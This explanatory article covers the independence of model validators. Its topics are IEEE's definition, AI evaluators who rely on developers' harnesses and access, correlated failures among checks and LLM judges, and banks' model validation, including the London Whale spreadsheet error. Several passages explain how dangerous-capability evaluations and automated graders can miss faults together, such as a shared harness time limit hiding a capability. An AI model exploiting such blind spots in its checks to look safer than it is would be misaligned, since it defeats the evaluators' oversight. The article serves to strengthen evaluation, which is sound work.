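# Independence of model validation when evaluators share tools and data with developers

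## What it means for a model evaluator to be independent

Model validation means checking whether a model does what its developer claims and is fit for its intended use. Banks validate the formulas behind their lending, space agencies validate flight software, and AI companies and outside testers validate language models. Most fields that rely on validation want someone other than the developer to do it, because organisations that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). This separation is a matter of degree, since an evaluator can have its own name, office and staff and still depend on the developer for nearly everything it uses in the evaluation.

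Suppose a company has built a language model and wants to know whether the model would help an amateur break into a corporate network. The company writes a test, runs it and records a pass because the model gave no dangerous help. It then invites an outside firm, whose staff log in to the company's servers, run the same test program and also report a pass. What does the second pass add to the first?

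The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classes a rerun with identical prompts and scoring as "confirmation". A rerun can show that the original result was not a fluke, and it can expose mistakes the company made in following its own procedure. But it does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. A hacking exercise, to use one of the Forum's examples, may test only puzzle-solving. Its score will be the same whoever runs it. The Forum also credits reruns with revealing that a model is sensitive to small changes of wording, but an identical rerun cannot reveal this because the wording stays the same. The Forum uses a separate term, "robustness", for assessments in which outsiders apply methods of their own choosing.

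OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment. The firm in the example borrowed the company's test, so its assessment shares any blind spots in that test.

### Terms

The developer is the organisation or team that builds the model, such as OpenAI or a bank's credit-modelling team. The evaluator is whoever checks it, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a second team inside the same bank.

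Validation covers the first two questions on NTIA's list for auditors, which are whether the system is fit for purpose where people will use it and whether it performs as claimed. The answers can differ, since a medical model may score as advertised on English questions and still be unfit for a clinic whose patients write in Swahili.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 software bugs and the checks that a repaired program must pass. Where no simple check exists, a second language model often scores the answers, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026).

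The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and limits, runs it and records the score. In the break-in test, the harness would set up a mock network, give the model a command line, stop it after four hours and define what counts as breaking in. Many earlier evaluations needed less of this software because they treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

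Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. An evaluator may rewrite the instructions, allow ten attempts instead of one, or add a search tool. Poor elicitation lowers the score, which on a test for dangerous abilities makes the model look safer than it is. Two evaluators can therefore reach different verdicts with the same model and questions. This is why OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* includes the harness, elicitation methods and available resources among the things an assessment should disclose.

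A held-out set consists of test questions that the evaluator keeps from the developer, so that nobody can fit the model to them.

### The engineering definition

Software engineers settled on a definition of independence long before anyone tested language models. It appears in IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating software that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers first published in 1986. An annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) defines independent verification and validation by technical, managerial and financial independence. IEEE marks the annex "informative", meaning that it is not binding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013) endorsed the 2004 edition, with clarifications and exceptions, for the safety systems of nuclear power plants. IEEE (2025) has since published a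 newer edition that also covers hardware and whole systems.

For technical independence, the checkers must not have taken part in building the software, and they should form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. Technical independence also extends to tools, as discussed below.

Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers is responsible for the checking. The checkers choose which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use, what schedule to follow and which problems to pursue. They report their findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time. They do not need the developers' prior approval, and the developers may not put "direct or indirect" pressure on them.

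Financial independence means that an organisation independent of the developer controls the checking budget. IEEE's concern is that a developer who controls this budget could divert the money when the project runs late, leaving the checks unfinished.

The rule on shared tools is part of technical independence. By default, the checkers use or develop their own test and analysis tools. IEEE allows them to share the developer's computer support environment (compilers, assemblers and utilities), or a system simulation if an independent version would cost too much. The checkers must run qualification tests on a shared tool to make sure it has no errors that could mask errors in the software under test. Off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use don't need these tests, and for them it is most important to verify the input data.

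A harness is hard to classify under this scheme. It runs the test and computes the result, so it is a test and analysis tool of the kind that evaluators should supply themselves. A developer could reply that its mock corporate network is a simulation too expensive to build twice, and that may be a fair argument. The evaluator would still need to run a qualification test on the harness. For example, it could replace the model with a script that certainly does break in, and check whether the harness records a break-in. A widely used public harness might in time fall under the exemption for off-the-shelf tools, but one that a developer recently wrote for a single model lacks the record of use that would justify it.

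IEEE also grades five common arrangements on each of the three parameters.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor, itself a developer | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
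| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, checking mainly that colleagues followed procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical form where a failure could kill people, lose a mission or do significant social or financial damage. IEEE also sees advantages in the closer arrangements, since integrated checkers give developers rapid feedback and internal ones know the system. "Embedded" has since taken on a different meaning in AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses it for outside evaluators who get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. On IEEE's scale, this arrangement is closer to the integrated form, provided the evaluators also control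 their own budget and agenda.

The firm in the opening example did not choose the technique or which parts of the model to examine, and it ran the developer's tool without a qualification test. It therefore falls short of classical independence, even though it is a separate organisation. If the developer also controls the firm's fee, the firm satisfies only one part of the three parameters, which is that its staff did not build the model.

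NASA reports in its software handbook that problems surfaced well into the operation of the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. It adds that new analysis approaches, tools and perspectives reveal further problems, some of which could have severe consequences for the crew. This is a programme's account of its own usefulness, and it gives no rate for such discoveries, but it suggests that weak staff don't explain every missed fault.

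### What AI evaluators need besides

IEEE's annex is written for a project whose managers oversee both developers and checkers, so the checkers can report to them. AI evaluators seldom have anyone above both them and the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside evaluations typically happen because a developer opts in or commissions and pays for them.

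In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define independence for that situation by three conditions, all of which they consider necessary. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. They must be able to run and repeat the tests. They must also have the institutional continuity to keep assessing over time. An evaluator that meets one condition can still fail another. For example, it may be free to publish whatever it likes but rely on borrowed computers that the lender can take back, or it may own excellent equipment but work under a contract that restricts what it can report.

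Free judgement corresponds closely to IEEE's managerial independence, except that Adan and colleagues also worry about suppliers such as cloud companies. The other two conditions, continuity and the ability to repeat a test, go beyond the annex. IEEE's financial rule protects the budget of a project in progress, whereas continuity means that the evaluator will still be at work when the next model comes out. Repeating a test depends on what Adan and colleagues call infrastructure authority, which is control over computing power, data, funding and model access. They distinguish this from design authority, the power to decide what to test and how to score it. In the African evaluation projects they studied, design authority alone never brought more than partial independence.

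The newer definition, from Adan and colleagues, is weaker on tools. An evaluator with a permanent copy of the developer's harness, guaranteed access to every new model, secure funding and freedom to publish would meet all three of its conditions. Under IEEE's rule, that evaluator would still have to show that the harness does not hide errors. The two definitions work better together than either does alone, because the newer one is mainly about who controls the evaluation, while IEEE's also covers what the evaluation's tools have in common with the developer's.

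### Five channels of dependence

Evaluators of the most advanced models need logs, data and model access from the developers. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that these developers largely control what an evaluation covers, who conducts it, who pays for it, what reaches the public and how people interpret the results. An evaluator's dependence on a developer can come from test questions, test software, access and permission to publish, money, or personal ties. Separating these sources makes it easier to trace how a result goes wrong.

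Test questions create dependence when the developer wrote them, paid for them or saw them before it finished the model, because a high score may then reflect preparation. Test software includes the harness, its settings and any language model used for grading. The developer also controls access by deciding which version of the model an evaluator sees, for how long and through what interface. Most outside evaluations of leading models have gone through an API, according to Charnock and colleagues. An API is a remote connection for sending requests to a model and receiving its answers, and evaluators who use one see little of the systems and staff around the model. Publication belongs with access because the same contract often governs both.

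Financial ties include fees, free computing and the hope of another contract. Personal ties, such as those to former colleagues, future employers or people who have shared an office with the evaluator for a month, are harder to cover in a contract. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may soften their findings if they rely on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff.

### Bias and shared error

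These channels can spoil a result in two ways. One is bias, where something pushes the evaluator towards an answer, even without instructions or threats from anybody. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators may feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. An evaluator knows who will decide on that access, and may look a little less hard or word a finding more gently.

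The other is shared error, where the evaluator honestly repeats the developer's mistake. Suppose the harness in the break-in test stops every attempt after four hours, but the model would have got in after five. The developer records a pass. The outside firm has no stake in the answer and wants to find faults, but it runs the same harness and also records a pass.

IEEE's account of internal checking describes both problems. Checkers from inside the developer's organisation may overlook an error because they share the assumptions or development environment that hid it from their colleagues. Peer pressure may also affect how aggressively they test. One way to distinguish the two problems is to imagine changing one element at a time. Replacing the firm with a wholly disinterested evaluator would remove the bias but leave the four-hour limit in place. If the original firm instead used its own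 harness, that might remove the limit, but the firm would still want next year's contract.

An evaluator's ties to the developer and errors in shared tools or data need different remedies. Paying evaluators from a neutral fund won't fix a faulty grader, and an evaluator who is afraid of losing access will still be afraid when using separate software. Bias from money or friendship usually favours the developer, but a shared error can either help or hurt it. For example, a time limit that makes a model look safe on a hacking test would also make it look less capable on a test the developer hoped to advertise.

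Sharing test questions and software mostly leads evaluators to repeat the developer's errors, though a developer that picks flattering questions can also bias an unbiased evaluator's results. Money and personal ties mostly produce bias. Depending on the developer for access can cause both error and bias, because evaluators with restricted access can miss faults and those afraid of losing access may hold back criticism. A developer that controls publication can mislead the public even when the evaluator is unbiased and correct, by removing findings before publication.

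Shared error is the easier of the two to miss, because the evaluator's good faith doesn't make it any less likely. The value of a passing result from the outside firm therefore depends on how often its check would be wrong in the same cases as the developer's.

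## Why two checks that share tools or data can fail together

How much the outside firm adds in the break-in example depends on three numbers. Suppose the model really can break into the network. The developer's check misses this with probability p₁, and the firm's check misses it with probability p₂. The third number, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the correlation between the two misses. The chance that both checks miss is:

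P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If ρ is 0, the misses are independent, so a miss by one check doesn't change the chance that the other misses. The formula then reduces to p₁p₂. If ρ is 1, the checks always miss together. If ρ is negative, each check tends to catch what the other misses.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If a check scores 1 when it misses the fault and 0 when it catches it, its average score is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The product of the two checks' scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is P(both miss). Subtracting p₁p₂ from that average gives the covariance, which is how much more often both checks miss than they would if they were independent. Correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Solving for P(both miss) gives the formula.

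Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and that each check misses it 10% of the time but never gives a false alarm. Each check then passes all 800 harmless models and 20 of the dangerous ones. If a model passes one check, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 20 in 820, or 2.4%. The table shows how a second pass changes that chance.

| ρ | Both checks miss | Dangerous models that pass twice | Chance that a model is dangerous after two passes |
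|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 of 802 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 of 811 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 20 of 820 | 2.4% |

An independent second check cuts the remaining risk about tenfold. If the two checks' failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the second check cuts that risk by less than half, and at ρ = 1 it doesn't reduce it at all.

A shared harness can produce a ρ near 0.5. Suppose a flaw in the harness, such as the four-hour limit, hides the capability 5% of the time, and each team's own mistakes bring its miss rate up to 10%. Both teams then miss it together about 5.3% of the time, which gives a ρ of 0.47. Hiring more teams barely helps, because teams that share the harness will still all miss the capability at least 5% of the time.

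### The 27 programs

People can also make the same mistakes without sharing any tools. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming. In this method, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Predictions of very high reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

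Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. They all worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that a common set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

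Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. The researchers' statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Having programmers work far apart gave little protection against shared failures. An Irvine program failed on all 323 of the inputs that one Virginia program got wrong.

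Some shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

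Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. They argued that the experiment lacked the strict rules on isolation and communication that N-version programming requires. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, lists such rules and diversity requirements as part of the development process. In the critics' own experiment at UCLA, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

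Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults cannot show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no statistical test of independence in the UCLA papers. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities that used a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the NASA result counters the charge that casual methods produced Knight and Leveson's finding.

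Extra versions still improve reliability on average, but by less than they would if the versions failed independently. In the experiment, a majority vote among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, likewise conclude that diverse software is more reliable on average than a single version in the known experiments.

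### Why hard cases are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never meet can write programs that fail together. They give each input x a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. The programs of two randomly chosen programmers both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ², which equals p² plus the variance of θ, where p is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications. In the joint-miss formula, ρ equals the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p).

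Two coins illustrate the effect. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the condition that applies to both is chosen at random. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of tosses, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

The effect grows when a few cases are much harder than the rest. Suppose 90% of dangerous capabilities are easy to detect and each evaluator misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each evaluator misses 55% of them. Each evaluator's overall miss rate is still 10%. But even two evaluators who share no tools, data or staff will both miss 3.25% of the capabilities, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent, and nearly all of those joint misses will be hard cases.

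Programs that rarely fail can still fail together. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on average twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the rate below one in a billion. When some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs.

### Shared mistakes among language models

When one language model grades another, mistakes they share affect the evaluation directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's with 349 models and Helm with 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared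 with 13% for random choices.

After the researchers controlled for accuracy and other characteristics, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ, which depends on how often both are wrong.

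Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ. They asked language models to judge which of two answers was better, then compared the models' choices with trusted labels. For each panel of n judges, they also calculated the equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The results below all come from the same 400 pairs of answers.

| Panel of judges | Average accuracy | Average ρ | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
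|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel from three rival companies had the most correlated errors. With an error rate of 8% each and a ρ of 0.56, the joint-miss formula gives a 4.8% chance that two of these judges err together, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. Adding the weaker models brought in more independent evidence, but the three strong judges still had the most accurate vote, so lower correlation does not guarantee a more accurate panel.

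Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for how hard the small models found each item. The correlation among the leading models hardly changed, which suggests that some items are hard for these models in particular. Bad labels are another possible cause, since two judges who are both right will appear to share an error if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers deliberately corrupted up to 10% of the labels, ρ changed little. However, they ran this test on a panel of weak judges, and label errors could matter more for judges who are wrong only 8% of the time.

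*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's 1980s experiment with the original specification, using AI coding agents in place of students. They kept 48 programs, written in three programming languages with models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single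 programs to 131 for groups of three.

### Separate staff, separate methods

Separate staff therefore do not guarantee separate errors. The Virginia and Irvine students had different teachers and no contact, and competing AI companies have separate workforces, but their programs and models still failed together. An outside firm that uses the developer's harness has another source of correlated errors that the students didn't have.

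Using different methods from the developer can matter as much as reporting honestly. Suppose the developer and two outside firms would each miss a dangerous capability 10% of the time. The first firm reports everything it finds, but it shares enough with the developer that the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5. The second firm's methods are fully independent, but it suppresses half of its findings for fear of losing the contract, so it fails to report the capability 55% of the time. The chance that the second firm and the developer both let a dangerous model through is 10% of 55%, or 5.5%, the same as for the first firm and the developer.

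Two checks that use different methods can share fewer misses than independent checks would, if one is good at detecting what the other often misses. The evaluators in the earlier example miss 5% of easy capabilities and 55% of hard ones, which is 10% overall. A second check that misses about 10.6% of the easy capabilities and 5% of the hard ones also misses 10% overall. If one of the evaluators is paired with this check, both miss the same capability 0.75% of the time, compared with 1% for independent checks.

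Superficial variety does much less to prevent shared failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement possible if failures were independent, and only 24% when one model had written all five. Changing the prompt's style made almost no difference. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), errors were correlated even between language models and a cheaper, faster kind of automated judge.

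Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict which models make the same errors than comparing their developers' names. They compressed two models' answers together, like a computer file, to see how many patterns the models had in common. Across 38 models, the least similar pairs had about half the excess shared errors of the most similar pairs. Because some excess remained in the least similar pairs, the method can help to choose a second grader but cannot certify it as independent.

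### What the formula leaves out

Using the formula requires a value for ρ, which evaluators rarely have. To measure it, they need cases where the truth is already known, such as models with deliberately planted dangerous capabilities. If each check misses 10% of 200 planted capabilities, independent checks should both miss about 2 of them, and checks with a ρ of 0.5 should both miss about 11. Evaluators could detect that difference, but few have 200 realistic cases, and a ρ measured on planted faults may not hold for natural ones. Measuring ρ also gets harder as failures become rarer. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

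A single correlation ρ also averages over very different faults. Two checks may make nearly independent errors on hacking and almost identical errors on biology. Such variation is why Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one number could capture the problem. With three or more checks, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them miss the same fault. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors cluster in a small group of judges, the average ρ can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable.

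The miss rates also limit ρ. If one check misses 10% of the time and the other 30%, they cannot both miss more than 10% of the time, so ρ cannot exceed about 0.51. A low ρ may therefore mean only that one check is much worse than the other. The worked example also assumes that harmless models never fail a check and that the 20% starting estimate is right. Evaluators may not know whether either assumption holds, and for dangerous capabilities that no one has yet seen in a model, p₁ and p₂ are guesses too.

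## How banks separate model validators from model builders

Bank regulators asked for separation between model validators and model builders well before most of today's AI companies existed. In banking, a model is a method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. These estimates help determine how much risk a trader may take and how much capital a bank must hold, so a bank can profit from a model that understates risk. The validators usually work for the same bank as the builders, so the arrangement resembles IEEE's internal form.

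### The rules from 2000 to 2026

In *Model Validation* (2000), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, told banks to keep validation independent from model construction "to the extent feasible". Best practice was for validators to record their tests and their reasons for accepting a model before the bank used it. Internal auditors would then confirm that no model had bypassed validation. A small bank without enough staff for this could have its senior managers approve important models instead.

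The OCC warned that model builders could make changes that "help evade risk limits or disguise losses". For example, slightly lowering the assumed volatility of interest rates can shrink a bank's estimated exposure, and senior managers will rarely notice. The OCC therefore wanted an independent party to approve changes to the code.

The OCC also rejected the idea that a model bought from a vendor needs no check because it has "met the market test". It said that banks that validated vendor models properly often found material processing errors. This finding is a reason for caution about IEEE's exemption for off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use.

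In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, replaced the bulletin with longer guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. This depends on their incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model has the wrong incentives, one who cannot follow the mathematics lacks competence, and one whom the traders can ignore lacks influence.

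The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance in April 2026 with a much shorter version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Depends on "incentives, competence, and influence" | Needs expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing to bring about change |
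| Reporting lines | Separate lines may support independence, but "actions and outcomes" are the test | Quality depends on rigour "rather than on organizational structure" |
| Incentives | Validators should have no stake in the verdict, and their pay should reward critical review | Banks should deal with conflicts of interest, such as "misalignment of incentives" between builders and validators |
| Vendor models | Vendors should supply test results and evidence of how they built the model, and banks should check it against their own outcomes | Banks should understand the model and monitor its results, though vendors may withhold code, data or methods |
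| Common data | "Common assumptions, data, or methodologies" can make several models fail together | The same warning, in the same words |

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) concludes that the agencies now put less emphasis on independence. The change on reporting lines is modest, since the 2011 guidance already said that independence "is not an end in itself". The agencies made larger cuts elsewhere, dropping the advice on validators' pay, the statement that control staff should have authority to restrict a model's use, and the passage on checking computer code. The provisions on pay and authority protect against bias, and code checks protect against errors that validators would otherwise inherit.

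The later version keeps the warning about several models relying on the same data, but neither version applies it to a validator and a builder who share data.

The agencies also stated in 2026 that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or whose poor control of its models leads to unsafe or unsound practices. Orrick reports complaints that examiners had applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The agencies now expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

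Regulators excluded generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own, from their guidance on model risk as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that predicts defaults but not a language model that reads loan applications. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use such systems. Later that year, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI (OCC, 2026). In the framework, the OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation".

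### A validation, step by step

Suppose a bank has built a model that estimates a small business's chance of defaulting within a year. The validator first reviews the concept. She reads the builder's documents, asks why he chose these variables, and changes the inputs to see whether the estimates move sensibly. At this stage she depends heavily on the builder's account and on tests he ran during development. The 2011 guidance calls the developer an important source of information, but not one to rely on as "an objective or sole source".

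Next the validator checks the data. She compares a sample of loan records with the bank's ledger and the signed contracts, and asks whether past borrowers resemble the ones the bank will lend to now. Problems caused by reusing the builder's data are easy to miss at this step. If the builder deleted loans with incomplete records, and struggling firms tend to leave incomplete records, his cleaned file will contain too few defaults. Every loan left in the file will still match the ledger, so she has to go back to the raw records to see what is missing.

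The third step is to rebuild the model or compare it with another. In 2000 the OCC recommended independently building an identical model where the code is simple, as in most spreadsheets. If two people program the same formula separately and get exactly the same results, a coding error is unlikely. This inference is safer than the assumption behind N-version programming, because two programs that are wrong in different ways will usually disagree, which reveals the problem. But a rebuilt model repeats any mistake in the written formula, and rerunning the builder's code repeats any coding errors as well.

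A full rebuild of a complex model may cost too much. The validator can instead read the code line by line, or use a challenger model, which estimates the same thing by another method. If the two models disagree, the challenger may be the one at fault. Agreement can also mislead, and the 2011 guidance warns against a "false degree of comfort". For example, if the validator fits the challenger to the builder's cleaned file, both models will underestimate defaults for the same reason.

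In the fourth step, which bankers call back-testing, the validator compares the model's forecasts with outcomes from a period the builder did not use. If the model gives 10,000 borrowers an average default chance of 2%, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, chance alone would usually move the total by fewer than 30. A count of 290 would suggest that the model is too optimistic, although a recession could also cause many firms to default at once. Back-testing gives the validator evidence that the builder did not produce, provided that the builder had no say in what counts as a default. It is slow because the validator must wait for borrowers to repay or default.

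Finally, the validator reports her findings. Under the 2011 guidance, a model with significant deficiencies should stay out of use, or operate under tight limits, until the bank resolves them. The guidance also allows builders to do some of the validation work, as long as an independent person reviews it critically and does further checks.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a separate group for reviewing models in 2012, when its Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind the trades the London Whale because the trades were so large. Two 2013 reports describe what went wrong with the office's risk model, one by a JPMorgan management task force and the other, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

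The model calculated value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on 95% of trading days. In January 2012 the office was over its value-at-risk limit. A mathematician there had been working on a new model at the request of his boss at the time, a trader who thought the existing model overstated the risk. The mathematician had never built a value-at-risk model before and, according to the task force, asked for more support than he received.

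The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model at the end of January, after the investment office pressed it to hurry. The reviewers had noticed that staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and described the process as "error prone". They did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, because they assumed a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. They also required only limited back-testing.

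One spreadsheet was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct result would be 10 divided by 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10 divided by 210, or 4.8%. The task force concluded that this error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the value at risk.

The Senate investigators found that the office's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million when the new model took effect. The portfolio's net size roughly tripled over the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion. In April the bank reported that the office's value at risk had averaged $67 million that quarter. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The error does not explain the whole difference, because the two models also used different methods.

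Ordinary validation steps could have caught this error. A reviewer who programmed the intended formula from scratch would have got numbers that differed from the spreadsheet's. Back-testing could also have helped. Losses should exceed a correct 95% value at risk on about 12 or 13 of 250 trading days. If the reported figure is half what it should be and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it on about 51 days.

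The JPMorgan case partly supports the regulators' 2026 statement that rigour matters more than structure, since the bank had the structure. But the reviewers were also under pressure from an office that wanted a lower number, so their group's formal separation had not given it enough influence. Outside supervision also failed. The Senate investigators criticised the OCC, whose examiners worked on the bank's premises, for not following up reports that the office had broken its risk limits.

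### Do banks' models favour the banks?

Economists have measured how common such bias is across many banks by studying the rules on capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses. Under international rules known as Basel II, large banks may use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. A lower estimate generally means the bank needs less capital for the loan, so it can lend more with the same capital.

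In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared US banks' own risk estimates for loans that several of them had made jointly to the same company. Because the borrower was the same, a consistent gap between two banks' estimates had to come from the banks. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of risk, even after the researchers controlled for fixed differences between banks. Across a portfolio, the average estimated chance of default differed by as much as 1 percentage point. A gap of that size could raise a bank's main capital ratio by up to 33%.

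This comparison shows which banks were more optimistic, but not which were right. Low-capital banks might have been more optimistic because they knew their borrowers better. Plosser and Santos tested this against the interest rates on the loans and found that low-capital banks' estimates explained those rates less well than better-capitalised banks' estimates did, which would be unlikely if the low-capital banks knew more.

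*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) compares banks' estimates of default risk with actual defaults. German banks began using their own models to calculate capital requirements in 2007 and moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages. For a time, capital requirements therefore depended on a bank's own estimates for some of its loans but not for others.

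Loans under the new system defaulted at rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had estimated. The financial crisis began soon after the change and could explain part of the gap, but the researchers did not find the same underestimation in loans still under the old system, which the crisis also hit. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk.

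German supervisors had to approve these models before banks could use them for capital requirements, so the researchers measured the bias that remained after official review. Neither study shows how large the bias would have been without any review, or whether banks with stronger validation teams had less of it.

### The regulator's own models

In its annual stress test, the Federal Reserve uses its own models rather than the banks' to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The banks supply detailed data on their loans, securities and income, and the results help set their capital requirements. A bank can't lower its requirement by adjusting a formula, as it might with an internal model.

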